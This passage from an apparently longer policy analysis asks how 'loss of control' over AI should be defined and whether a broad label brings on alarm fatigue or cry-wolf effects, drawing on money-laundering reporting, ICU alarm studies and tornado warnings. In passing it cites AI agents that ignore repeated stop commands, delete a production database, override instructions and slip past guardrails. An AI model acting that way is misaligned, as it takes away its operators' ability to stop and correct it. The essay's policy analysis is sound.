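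### Why researchers' definitions differ

Besides severity, researchers disagree about how capable the AI has to be, as Stix and colleagues found in their review of definitions. Some writers reserve "loss of control" for systems more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some define it as a loss of control and others as a loss of oversight, which differ because people can watch a system they are unable to stop. Researchers also disagree about whether control must be hard to regain. The strict definition requires this and the EU Code doesn't, so the wiped production database that Stix and colleagues class as only a deviation could still qualify under the Code.

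Stix and colleagues hoped that older industries would settle the definition, but these industries use the term even more loosely. Car safety regulators apply it to a vehicle that turns away from the driver's intended path. In aviation it can mean a departure from the planned flight path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. These uses are a problem for the view that only the strict sense is correct. In ordinary English, too, a driver who skids on ice for two seconds has lost control of the car, even if no harm comes of it.

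The same review gives some idea of what AI researchers have in mind. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for detailed scenarios and kept any that met at least one of four definitions, including the Hawley–Blumenthal one. That definition is so wide that the other three must have made little difference, and the filter should have let in plenty of minor mishaps. Yet of the 40 scenarios it produced, all 12 whose cost they could estimate were disasters.

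That suggests that people who write about loss of control at length are mostly thinking of catastrophes. The evidence is imperfect, because Stix and colleagues chose works about the effects of future AI progress, and few people write detailed scenarios about minor incidents such as a deleted folder. Most of the works didn't use the term "loss of control", so the reviewers often supplied the label themselves.

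### The case for a wide definition

The best argument for a broad definition starts from why people want control. Most definitions concern control of the AI system itself, but Chin and colleagues point out that people ultimately care about other things, such as a reliable supply of food. They define control as setting and reaching goals, by which they mean goals of this kind.

A definition of loss of control that covers only AI systems people can't switch off will miss cases where they can't afford the consequences of doing so. Suppose a country's supermarkets depend on one AI system to plan their deliveries, and it starts to neglect the poorer districts. Engineers can switch it off, but all deliveries would then stop, so they leave it running. Nobody has lost control in the strict sense, because the off switch works. But the country can no longer reliably feed everyone, even though no AI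 has seized power. Chin and colleagues make the general point that disruption by AI can be enough for people to lose control, at capabilities far below superintelligence.

Their account also helps to explain what went wrong in a given case. They list four things that anyone in control needs:

- the ability to set goals and to change them
- a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening
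- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which they call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics
- parts whose own goals fit the overall goal

In the price file case, the web developer could see the edit and reverse it, so the loop worked. The last requirement failed because the agent put tidiness ahead of the instruction. When an agent ignores repeated commands to stop, the power to intervene has failed, which is more worrying. An advantage of treating a misplaced edit and a runaway system together is that an engineer could use the same four questions for both.

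People have goals at every level, down to the most trivial, and at the lowest level even the tenant whose chatbot refused to write a false accusation lost control. Chin and colleagues can accept this because they always ask who has lost control and at what level, but a legal definition must specify both. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill names the people, "human designers or operators", but sets no level, so a disregarded instruction about one file has the same status as a subverted shutdown.

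Bollinger and colleagues remark that a chatbot slipping past a guardrail technically counts as loss of control. But it meets neither of the two definitions they quote just before, the strict one and IST's, because the chatbot's operator can still constrain it or return it to an earlier safe state. The remark is true only under a list like Hawley and Blumenthal's, where breaking a rule is enough. Bollinger and colleagues treat loss of control as a matter of degree, which is reasonable for research, but a company that must decide whether to file a report needs to know which degree counts.

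### How more reports can mean less information

Somani and colleagues want governments to consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents. Banks have had a similar duty for decades, and the economist Előd Takáts analysed its side effects in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011).

His model has two main players, a bank and a government that wants to catch money launderers. The bank monitors its customers' transactions, at some cost, and judges how suspicious each one is, but can never be sure. It then decides which transactions to report. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank was, and uses the reports to choose what to investigate. It fines the bank if it later discovers laundering that the bank didn't report, but not for needless reports.

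The bank will therefore report a transaction whenever the expected fine for staying silent is greater than the cost of filing:

chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of a report

As the fine goes up, the bank reports transactions that look less and less suspicious. In a made-up example, a bank handles 10,000 transactions. Of these, 100 look very suspicious, and 50% of them are laundering. Another 900 look slightly odd, and 5% of them are laundering. The remaining 9,000 look ordinary, and 0.1% of them are laundering. A report costs $100 to file, the government discovers one in ten of the cases the bank misses, and investigators have time to look into 100 reports chosen at random.

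| Fine for a missed case | Transactions reported | Laundering among them | Found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 95 | about 10 |
| $2 million | 10,000 | 104 | about 1 |

At the highest fine, the bank reports every transaction. The reports include every laundering case, but they give the government no more information than if the bank had reported nothing, and investigators would do just as well by choosing transactions at random. The bank also has no reason to keep monitoring its customers, since it will report them whatever it finds. If fines are too low, the bank doesn't report even its worst suspicions. Takáts proposed reducing excessive fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

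Takáts found that American data fitted the model. Fines for missed reports increased, especially after the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, and banks filed many more reports. Prosecutions for money laundering fell, although estimates of the amount of laundering were roughly stable. These are national totals, so they can't show that the extra reports caused the fall, and many investigators also had to deal with terrorism after September 2001. But the figures do show that more reports don't necessarily lead to more prosecutions.

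### Where the comparison with AI fails

A law that combined the Hawley–Blumenthal list with heavy fines for missed reports would be close to Takáts's model. If a company's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day and disregarded an instruction in one of every thousand, it would have 10,000 events to report daily. It would be safest to report them all and leave the state to decide which ones mattered.

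No such law exists, and SB 53 differs from it in ways that make too few reports a more likely problem than too many. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so each fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. An AI developer also has to report a failure of its own product, rather than its customers' activity as a bank does, and may invite lawsuits or new rules by doing so. In the model, a low fine and a high cost of reporting both discourage reports. California reduced that cost somewhat by exempting the reports from its public records law.

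AI developers can also explain their reports better than the bank in Takáts's model can. A report under SB 53 must include a short description of the incident and the reasons it qualifies. Few companies train models large enough for the law to apply, so an official can read each report and call the sender. A report can also be useful without identifying a culprit. A hundred reports of edited files might reveal a fault that no single report would. Takáts's model leaves out this kind of learning because its reports serve only to choose targets for investigation.

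These differences would shrink if the duty became wider. Officials can't follow up 10,000 events a day by telephone. They could have a language model sort the events, as the Observatory did with its posts, but if companies sent thousands of near-identical one-line descriptions, the model would have little information to sort them by.

For now California has the opposite concern, that it will receive too little information about serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, urges the state to ensure that it receives enough, and treats how to sort that information as one of the main choices still to make. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks, so California's choices may spread.

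No public figures show how many reports developers filed under SB 53 in 2026. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must produce anonymised summaries for the legislature and the governor. These may combine reports from developers and the public, since the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page accepts both. A low total would not mean that few incidents had occurred, because by the state's own reading of the law, the Hugging Face hack did not have to be reported.

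## Hospital alarms and alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after exposure to many that need no action. Critics who fear that people will stop reacting to "loss of control" warnings are predicting something similar. Hospital staff receive alarms directly, and each one might concern a dying patient, whereas investigators' main problem when a bank reports every transaction is choosing where to look.

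### Why most alarms need no action

A bedside monitor in an intensive care unit tracks heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It triggers an alarm when a measurement stays outside a set limit for a few seconds, when software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or when a sensor fails.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco throughout March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

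Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of rhythm disturbance and judged 88.8% of them false. Brushing one's teeth, for example, can produce a trace that looks like a lethal arrhythmia. The overall figure depends heavily on one patient, who accounted for 45% of the alarms checked because their heartbeat was too faint in some of the monitor's leads. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a form of cardiac arrest, were false, compared with 95% of those for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which patients usually tolerate well.

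An alarm can also be accurate but need no action. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment.

The hospital's settings caused many of the needless alarms. The manufacturer suggested an upper heart-rate limit of 150, but the hospital used 130. One patient with a persistent irregular rhythm averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and nobody raised the limit, so the monitor gave 211 alarms an hour for six days. The hospital had also added sound to several alarms that the manufacturer supplied as silent text, including the one for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which should not be treated, according to guidelines.

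Nurses hear the combined alarms from all the cautious settings, each of which is easy to defend on its own. All 12 of the long tachycardia episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died, so a monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would be too slow. A hospital is also more likely to be sued over a missed cardiac arrest than over an unnecessary alarm.

Alarms can also stay in use after the reason for them has weakened. Premature ventricular contractions, or extra heartbeats, set off 854,901 alarms in San Francisco that month, more than any other cause. In the 1960s doctors thought they led to lethal rhythms and gave patients drugs to suppress the extra beats. A trial published in 1989 found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo, but monitors still flag the beats. They remain a useful warning sign in at least one situation, when a patient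 has started a drug that can disturb the heart's electrical recovery. Drew and colleagues therefore suggest an alarm that combines the extra beats with a measurement of that disturbance.

### Deaths and response times

Much of the concern about alarm fatigue came from reports of deaths. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), a warning from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, lists 98 alarm-related events reported to the commission between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. It also describes a man with a head injury whose racing heart and falling oxygen set off alarms for about an hour before staff responded. By then he had irreversible brain damage.

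The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gives counts only for other factors. In 36 events somebody had wrongly turned off an alarm, possibly because of alarm fatigue. But in 30 events the alarm system was missing or inadequate, and in 25 events staff couldn't hear the alarm everywhere, so some patients were harmed by too little warning. Reporting was voluntary, and the Commission warns against inferring how common such events are.

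Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours to measure their responses to alarms directly. They used up to six cameras in a patient's room. An alarm counted as actionable if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In intensive care, 87.1% of alarms were non-actionable, as were 99.0% on an ordinary ward.

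The researchers then looked at alarms of potentially critical types that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They compared how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: modelled response | Intensive care: observed median | Ward: modelled response | Ward: observed median |
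|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 1.6 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 6.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 16.0 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min |

The modelled response times rise steadily, but the ward's observed median is lowest in the group with the most alarms. That group differs mainly in its slowest responses, with a quarter of its alarms going unanswered for almost an hour or longer, compared with about 18 minutes or longer in the group with the fewest. In intensive care, the top group contained only 27 alarms.

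Bonafide and colleagues included too few nurses in their study to adjust for workload. A nurse may be slow to reach a patient with many alarms because she is busy with another patient, or because she has just been in the room and knows that the child keeps kicking off a sensor. The "potentially critical" alarms were classified only by type, and very few required anyone to intervene. The study found slower responses, but mostly to children who were fine, so it can't show whether nurses were slower in real emergencies.

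A larger study from the same group, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), gives a reason for caution. It again found that fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable and that a typical response took over 10 minutes. But the number of recent non-actionable alarms no longer predicted response time once the researchers accounted for other factors. Nurses became slower as their shift went on, but they reached alarms for lethal arrhythmias in about a minute, so they were apparently still telling alarms apart.

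### Three mechanisms under one name

"Alarm fatigue" also lacks an agreed definition, according to a review of 32 publications, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025). The review proposes a definition that combines sensory overload, emotional strain and desensitisation, and most of the measurements it found were questionnaires. At least three different mechanisms could make a nurse respond more slowly, and each calls for a different remedy.

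Habituation is the fading of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without anything important following. A nurse who has habituated to an alarm stops noticing it without ever deciding to ignore it. Drew and colleagues describe a death in 2010 that would fit this explanation. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing the low heart-rate alarms that preceded the patient's cardiac arrest. If habituation is the cause, changing the alarm sound should help, at least for a while.

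A nurse can be fully attentive and still have good reason to ignore an alarm. She hears it, knows that alarms like it are nearly always false and finishes what she is doing. If 1% of alarms matter and each check takes two minutes, checking them all would take 200 minutes for each one that matters, and other patients may need that time more. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a qualitative study from 2026, quotes a participant who said that staff didn't rely on their poor electronic alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there". The remedy is to increase the share of alarms that matter.

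People don't always discount unreliable alarms sensibly. In probability matching, someone who learns that 10% of alarms are genuine responds to about 10% of them. If they can't tell which ones are genuine, they miss about nine in ten real emergencies.

Overload, the remaining mechanism, can occur even when every alarm is accurate, because attention is limited. Someone with six urgent tasks will do some of them late. Fewer alarms or more staff would solve this problem.

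Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate some of these mechanisms in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug warnings that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and 2013. These data are especially relevant to a verbal label such as "loss of control" because the alerts were written messages in patients' electronic records.

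Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. To look for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders for at least six months. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder, and late in the season many patients had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere.

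Ancker and colleagues interpret this as evidence for overload, but they count uninformative alerts as part of overload. A clinician who skips a repeated reminder because she dealt with it last month is sensibly discounting it. The results for six reminders also don't rule out habituation to text. The researchers cite another study in which clinicians' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

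### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

The monitors in the San Francisco study already graded their alarms, from three continual beeps for a crisis to silent text. Grading kept 85% of alarms silent but left 187 audible ones per bed per day. After the study, the hospital also silenced alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which Drew and colleagues expected to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. They calculated that waiting 10 seconds before sounding the tachycardia alarm would have removed 85% of the true tachycardia alarms.

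A randomised trial shows how hard it can be to reduce alarms with such ideas. Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, in *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2018), paired eight units of a children's hospital and chose one from each pair by coin toss. Staff on the chosen units used their daily safety meetings to discuss the patients with the most alarms, and often agreed to stop monitoring a child or to widen the alarm limits.

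Alarms fell by 135 a day for the patients whom staff discussed and by 38 a day for similar patients whom nobody discussed, a difference of 97. One would expect the smaller drop even without the intervention, because the patients were picked when their alarms were most frequent. Across whole units the intervention made no detectable difference, because staff discussed fewer than one patient per unit per day. None of the later emergency calls for the discussed patients was related to the changes, which suggests that the cuts did no harm but doesn't show that they made anyone safer.

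Two reviews from 2026 reach a similar conclusion. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) examined nine studies. In one, adjusting the alarm limits for heart rate and breathing by about 15% cut alarms that needed no action by up to 43%, but in another, the total number of alarms rose after staff tailored the limits to each patient. The studies rarely measured what happened to patients. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) also found that benefits varied and might not last, and that there was little direct evidence on patient safety.

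There is slightly better evidence that people respond more when useless warnings are removed. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug-interaction alerts before it retired the irrelevant ones, and 86% afterwards. The gain was modest, and part of it may be arithmetic, since removing alerts that pharmacists always override lowers the override rate even if nobody becomes more attentive.

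### From a sound to a word

At the San Francisco rate, a nurse with two patients would hear nearly 190 alarms in a 12-hour shift and have to decide how to respond to each. A legislator may come across "loss of control" in a briefing every few weeks and seldom has to act on it that day. Even in its record month, the Loss of Control Observatory recorded an average of about 11 incidents a day across all of X, far fewer than the alarms from a single hospital bed.

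Habituation is the mechanism least likely to carry over to the public. It depends on frequent repetition of nearly the same stimulus, and evidence for it is mixed even among clinicians who receive thousands of written alerts a year.

Overload could affect people who handle incidents one by one, such as the response team at an AI company or the state officials who would receive reports under a much wider version of SB 53. Like the clinicians in New York, they would read short written alerts, many of them near-duplicates, and accept or dismiss each one. Policy staff might feel a weaker effect. In a randomised trial of public health messages described by Ancker and colleagues, each additional message per week cut recipients' odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. But the trial measured memory, and someone who forgets a bulletin may still act on an urgent one.

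People need much less exposure to start discounting warnings. A journalist who looks into three "loss of control incidents" and finds that each was a deleted folder has good reason to expect the next to be similar. An incident-response team would learn even faster because it finds out what caused every alert, as a nurse does on reaching the bedside. Most newspaper readers never check, so their response depends more on whether they trust whoever issued the warning.

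The label also matters less when a description comes with it. At the children's hospital in the 2015 study, most alarms about a patient's condition also sent the nurse a text with the room number and the word "monitor", but not what was wrong. An on-call engineer who got a message reading only "loss of control" would learn about as little. If the message said that an agent had ignored two stop commands and could still delete customer data, she could judge its urgency without knowing how often the label had been wrong before.

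Hospitals can also record an event without sounding an alarm. San Francisco's system stored all 2.5 million alarms for later study, most of them silent, including those for extra heartbeats that sometimes precede more serious problems. An AI company could log every ignored instruction for researchers who study precursors, and alert an engineer only when an agent is still running after someone has tried to stop it.

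## Tornado warnings and the cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people trust a warner less and respond less to their warnings after false alarms, which are warnings not followed by the event they warned of. In Aesop's fable, the villagers stop coming after only two or three false alarms, so the effect could apply even to people who hear only occasional warnings about AI.

Tornado warnings in the United States provide some of the best data on the cry-wolf effect. The National Weather Service issues a warning when forecasters think a tornado has formed or is about to, and people in the area are supposed to take shelter at once. The Service also records whether a tornado followed. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of its tornado warnings over one five-year period were false alarms.

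The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in the laboratory first. In experiments described in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), he told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. They showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. But the volunteers had no way to protect themselves, so the experiments couldn't show whether people who are less frightened are also less likely to take shelter.

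Researchers who looked for the effect in real disasters mostly did not find it. Trainor and colleagues list studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes in which earlier false alarms made little difference to how people responded. For example, most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane said they would evacuate the next time.

### Casualties in places with more false alarms

The economists Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, reached a different conclusion using American tornado records from 1986 to 2004. They compared places by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected and injured 14% to 32% more, depending on the area and period over which they calculated the ratio.

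They controlled for other influences, including the tornado's strength and how much notice people had, but they counted casualties and didn't observe how people responded to warnings. Forecasters may issue more false alarms in hilly or wooded country because tornadoes are hard to see there. Residents would also have trouble seeing them, so more could die even if they trusted every warning.

Simmons and Sutter also estimated that false alarms and short notice did about equal harm, so the Service couldn't expect to save lives by trading one for the other. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters later made this trade by raising their threshold for issuing warnings, which meant fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that there was merit in reducing false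 alarms.

Missed tornadoes may also reduce trust. In a 2015 study by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, people who thought their warning system produced more false alarms or missed more tornadoes had less trust in the Weather Service, and people with less trust were less inclined to respond to a future warning. An organization that withholds warnings to protect its credibility can also lose credibility by missing real threats.

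### Two surveys that disagree

Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 households by telephone in counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning, and asked people what they had done. The survey covered 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, and each round of calls finished within a month of the event.

Most respondents underestimated how often the warnings were wrong. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of the counties had a false-alarm ratio above 50%. After the researchers accounted for other factors, the actual ratio didn't predict how frequent people thought false alarms were.

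A county's false alarm ratio did predict how residents behaved. For every increase of ten percentage points, the odds that a resident had taken some protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. The researchers call this the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms and protective behaviour, and urge caution in interpreting it. It is odd that false alarms would change the behaviour of people who don't think they have had many.

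*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether people had acted on an alert. The study used four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. The false-alarm ratio in respondents' counties averaged about 87%, but respondents put it at 39%, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual ratios.

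People who *believed* that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. Lim and colleagues call this counterintuitive. One possible reason is that people who follow the weather closely both take shelter more often and notice more false alarms.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement between the two teams, at least if their margins of error are right. Lim and colleagues' figures for their first two surveys imply that a ten-point rise in the ratio changed the odds of acting by between a 3% fall and a 15% rise. Trainor and colleagues found an 18% fall, which is well outside that range.

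But Trainor and colleagues' margin of error is probably too narrow. Everyone in a county had the same false-alarm ratio, so they had at most 17 places to compare, despite doing 804 interviews. If residents of two or three high-ratio counties were slow to shelter for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of basements, that could explain much of the result. Also, only 11% of the households they tried completed an interview.

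Lim and colleagues covered many more counties, but with less contrast between them. About 30% of their participants lived where every warning in five years had been false. The study also relied on people's memories of a tornado that could have happened years earlier. When asked about the future, which is easy to answer but hard to check, 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, and 44% said it would make them more critical of it.

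### An experiment with road salt

An experiment can avoid these problems because the researcher decides who gets the false alarms. In LeClerc and Joslyn's (2015) *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc's (2014) doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, details what appears to be the same experiment, with 354 students at the University of Washington.

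Salting cost $1,000 of play money. Leaving the roads unsalted cost nothing if the night stayed mild and $5,000 if it froze. Each student made 60 such decisions, with a forecast and advice from a computer, and could win a few real dollars by doing well. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights. LeClerc varied how likely a frost had to be before the computer advised salting:

| Computer advises salt when the chance of frost is at least | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Frosts it missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
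|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students' decisions matched the advice no more often than those of students who never saw it. Trust rose as false alarms fell, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, but compliance did not keep rising with it. At the 40% setting, students gave the computer their highest trust rating but ignored its advice, perhaps because it had missed 11 frosts.

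LeClerc also tested whether warning less often can restore compliance. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of their decisions. Keeping the threshold at 20% but adding the probability of frost raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of the students' choices from about $1,050 a night to $991. Someone who followed the advice perfectly would have averaged $920.

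The experiment tested only false-alarm rates from 53% to 68%, so it couldn't show what happens when warnings go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. Students losing play money are also in a very different position from a family deciding whether to leave home. But the benefit of adding a probability is encouraging, because forecasters can add one without withholding any warnings.

### Near misses and explanations

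Some false alarms probably damage trust less than others. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them mentioned lies.

People who know why a warning proved false can tell whether it was reasonable or careless. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, advises agencies to explain their false alarms, because people who understand the reason usually respond just as readily the next time. The Weather Service had no procedure for this when Trainor and colleagues wrote. Its warnings went out by siren, television and telephone, but nobody announced afterwards that a warning had been false,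 or why.

Near misses can make forecasters more credible. If a tornado touches down just outside the area under warning, the Service counts a false alarm, but a resident who sees the damage nearby has good reason to think the warning was sound. People may also be too relieved to feel cheated. Participants in Lim and colleagues' surveys reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger.

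Residents of Carnation, a small town in Washington State, showed no such goodwill toward their dam sirens, which sounded repeatedly when no flood was coming. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and waited for residents who never came. One of them said, "I just don't trust it anymore."

That evidence comes from a single town, and there is little evidence that explanations change behaviour. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, people who considered false alarms unjustified were no less likely to take protective action than people who considered them honest mistakes. People can also wrongly conclude from a near miss that they are safe. When Lim and colleagues asked people why they had not acted on an alert, 868 said that a previous experience indicated they were in no danger, while 459 doubted that the alert was accurate.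 Somebody whose house has survived three close tornadoes may trust the forecasters completely and still not take shelter. Mackie adds that warnings with a high false-alarm ratio become less effective over time, which suggests that explanations have limits.

### How many false alarms are worth it?

Even if false alarms do cost some trust, a good warning system will produce many of them. Meteorologists show this with a simple rule. Suppose that protecting yourself costs C, whether or not the danger arrives, and that it saves you a loss of L if it does. If the probability of the danger is p, going unprotected costs you p × L on average. Protection is therefore worthwhile when:

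p > C/L

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to the fable. If six villagers each give up an hour's work worth $10, together they lose $60. A wolf that eats three sheep worth $200 each does $600 of damage. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is therefore 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf, and as many as nine in ten of his shouts could be false. By this standard, the villagers were wrong to lose patience after two or three false alarms.

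In 2026, when critics were accusing AI researchers of crying wolf, Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, used the same asymmetry to defend people who warn of dangers that don't materialise. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as turning out for nothing, C/L is 1%, and stopping one attack is worth up to 99 false alarms. With 99 false alarms and one real one, the villagers turn out 100 times, which is as bad as losing the flock.

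Grace adds that the boy in the fable was lying, whereas people now use "crying wolf" for anyone who is openly alarmed about something that turns out fine. If one unfulfilled warning is enough to discredit someone, people who see a real but unlikely danger will stay silent until they are certain.

One worry is that this excuses everybody, because a person who warns of 1% risks will nearly always see nothing happen, whether the estimates are careful or invented. Grace accepts this and suggests keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them. That works well for storms, because a forecaster who makes a thousand 1% forecasts should see about ten come true. Nobody can score a person's single forecast of human extinction that way, but their predictions about smaller, nearer events would give some idea of their judgement.

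Grace's calculation also assumes that the villagers still respond to the hundredth alarm. The rule gives the number of false alarms worth answering, but people may stop answering long before that. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, some villagers already stay in bed on the second day.

### When fewer people respond

Roulston and Smith changed the rule to allow for this. They call the share of people who act on a warning the compliance rate, q. When a forecaster issues a warning, the expected cost is:

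q × C + (1 − q) × p × L

People who comply pay C for protection, and the rest risk losing L. If q, the share of people who comply, were fixed, the best policy would still be to warn whenever p, the probability of the event, exceeds C/L. But Roulston and Smith assumed that q falls as the false-alarm ratio rises. Lowering the threshold then causes more false alarms, which make people less likely to act on true ones.

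An invented example shows how this can raise the best threshold. Taking shelter costs a town $10,000 in lost work, and a tornado does $1 million more harm if everyone is in the open than if everyone is in a shelter, so C/L is 1%, as in Grace's argument. Over several years the town has 10 storms with a 60% chance of producing a tornado, 100 with a 6% chance and 400 with a 2% chance. That makes 20 tornadoes, which would do $20 million of extra harm if nobody ever took shelter.

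| Warn when the chance of a tornado is at least | Warnings | False alarms | Cost if everyone responds | Assumed response | Cost with that response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 510 | 96% | $5.1 million | 20% | $17.0 million |
| 6% | 110 | 89% | $9.1 million | 60% | $13.5 million |
| 60% | 10 | 40% | $14.1 million | 90% | $14.7 million |

If everyone always responds, the simple rule holds and the town should warn of every storm. But if the response falls as shown in the table, warning of every storm becomes the worst of the three policies, and the best threshold rises from 2% to 6%. A 60% threshold would be too high, because 14 of the 20 tornadoes would arrive without a warning.

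The result depends on how steeply the response rate falls as false alarms increase. If at least 44% of people still acted on the most frequent warnings, instead of 20%, warning of every storm would again be the best policy. Trainor and colleagues' interviews, which found a cry-wolf effect, suggest a gentler decline than the one in the table. If 90% of people respond when 40% of warnings are false, and the odds of responding then fall as they did in those interviews, about 75% would still respond when 96% are false. Warning of every storm would then cost $8.9 million, against $11.6 million for the 6% threshold. This extrapolates far from one uncertain estimate, but it suggests that Grace's conclusion could hold even if there is a moderate cry-wolf effect.

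Roulston and Smith's figures show that the best warning threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. The simplest version of their model assumes that every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common and that the compliance rate equals the threshold, so 30% of people heed a forecaster who warns at 30%. When protection costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold in this version is about 58%, whereas the simple rule would put it close to zero. Roulston and Smith note that Britain's Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

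The best threshold is lower when people tolerate more false alarms. In one version with C/L at 1%, about 40% of people heed a forecaster who warns at a 1% probability, and 79% heed one who warns at 30%. The best threshold is around 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts the expected cost by more than half. But raising the threshold reduces it by less than 5% when people are very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are rare, because these people act only on near-certain warnings, which the forecaster can seldom give.

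Roulston and Smith say that researchers poorly understand how false alarms affect compliance, and the conflicting tornado studies have not settled the question. They recommend that forecasters publish probabilities and let people apply their own thresholds. Forecasters then don't have to guess how many false alarms people will tolerate or what their costs are. Ten years later, LeClerc's road-salt experiment gave some support to publishing probabilities, but none to moderately raising the threshold for issuing a warning.

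### Wrong forecasts and inflated names

All of this research concerns false alarms, in which the Weather Service warns of a tornado and none comes. Most reports of "loss of control" in the wider sense describe something that did happen, such as an agent deleting a folder or carrying on after its user typed "stop". These reports are accurate but use too strong a name for the event, as a weather service would if it reported broken branches under the heading "Tornado".

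The tornado studies didn't test what happens when a service reports broken branches under the heading "Tornado", which might affect people quite differently from a false forecast. A false forecast gives people reason to doubt that the forecaster can predict tornadoes, whereas people who read about broken branches under that heading may still believe every detail the service publishes and discount only the heading.

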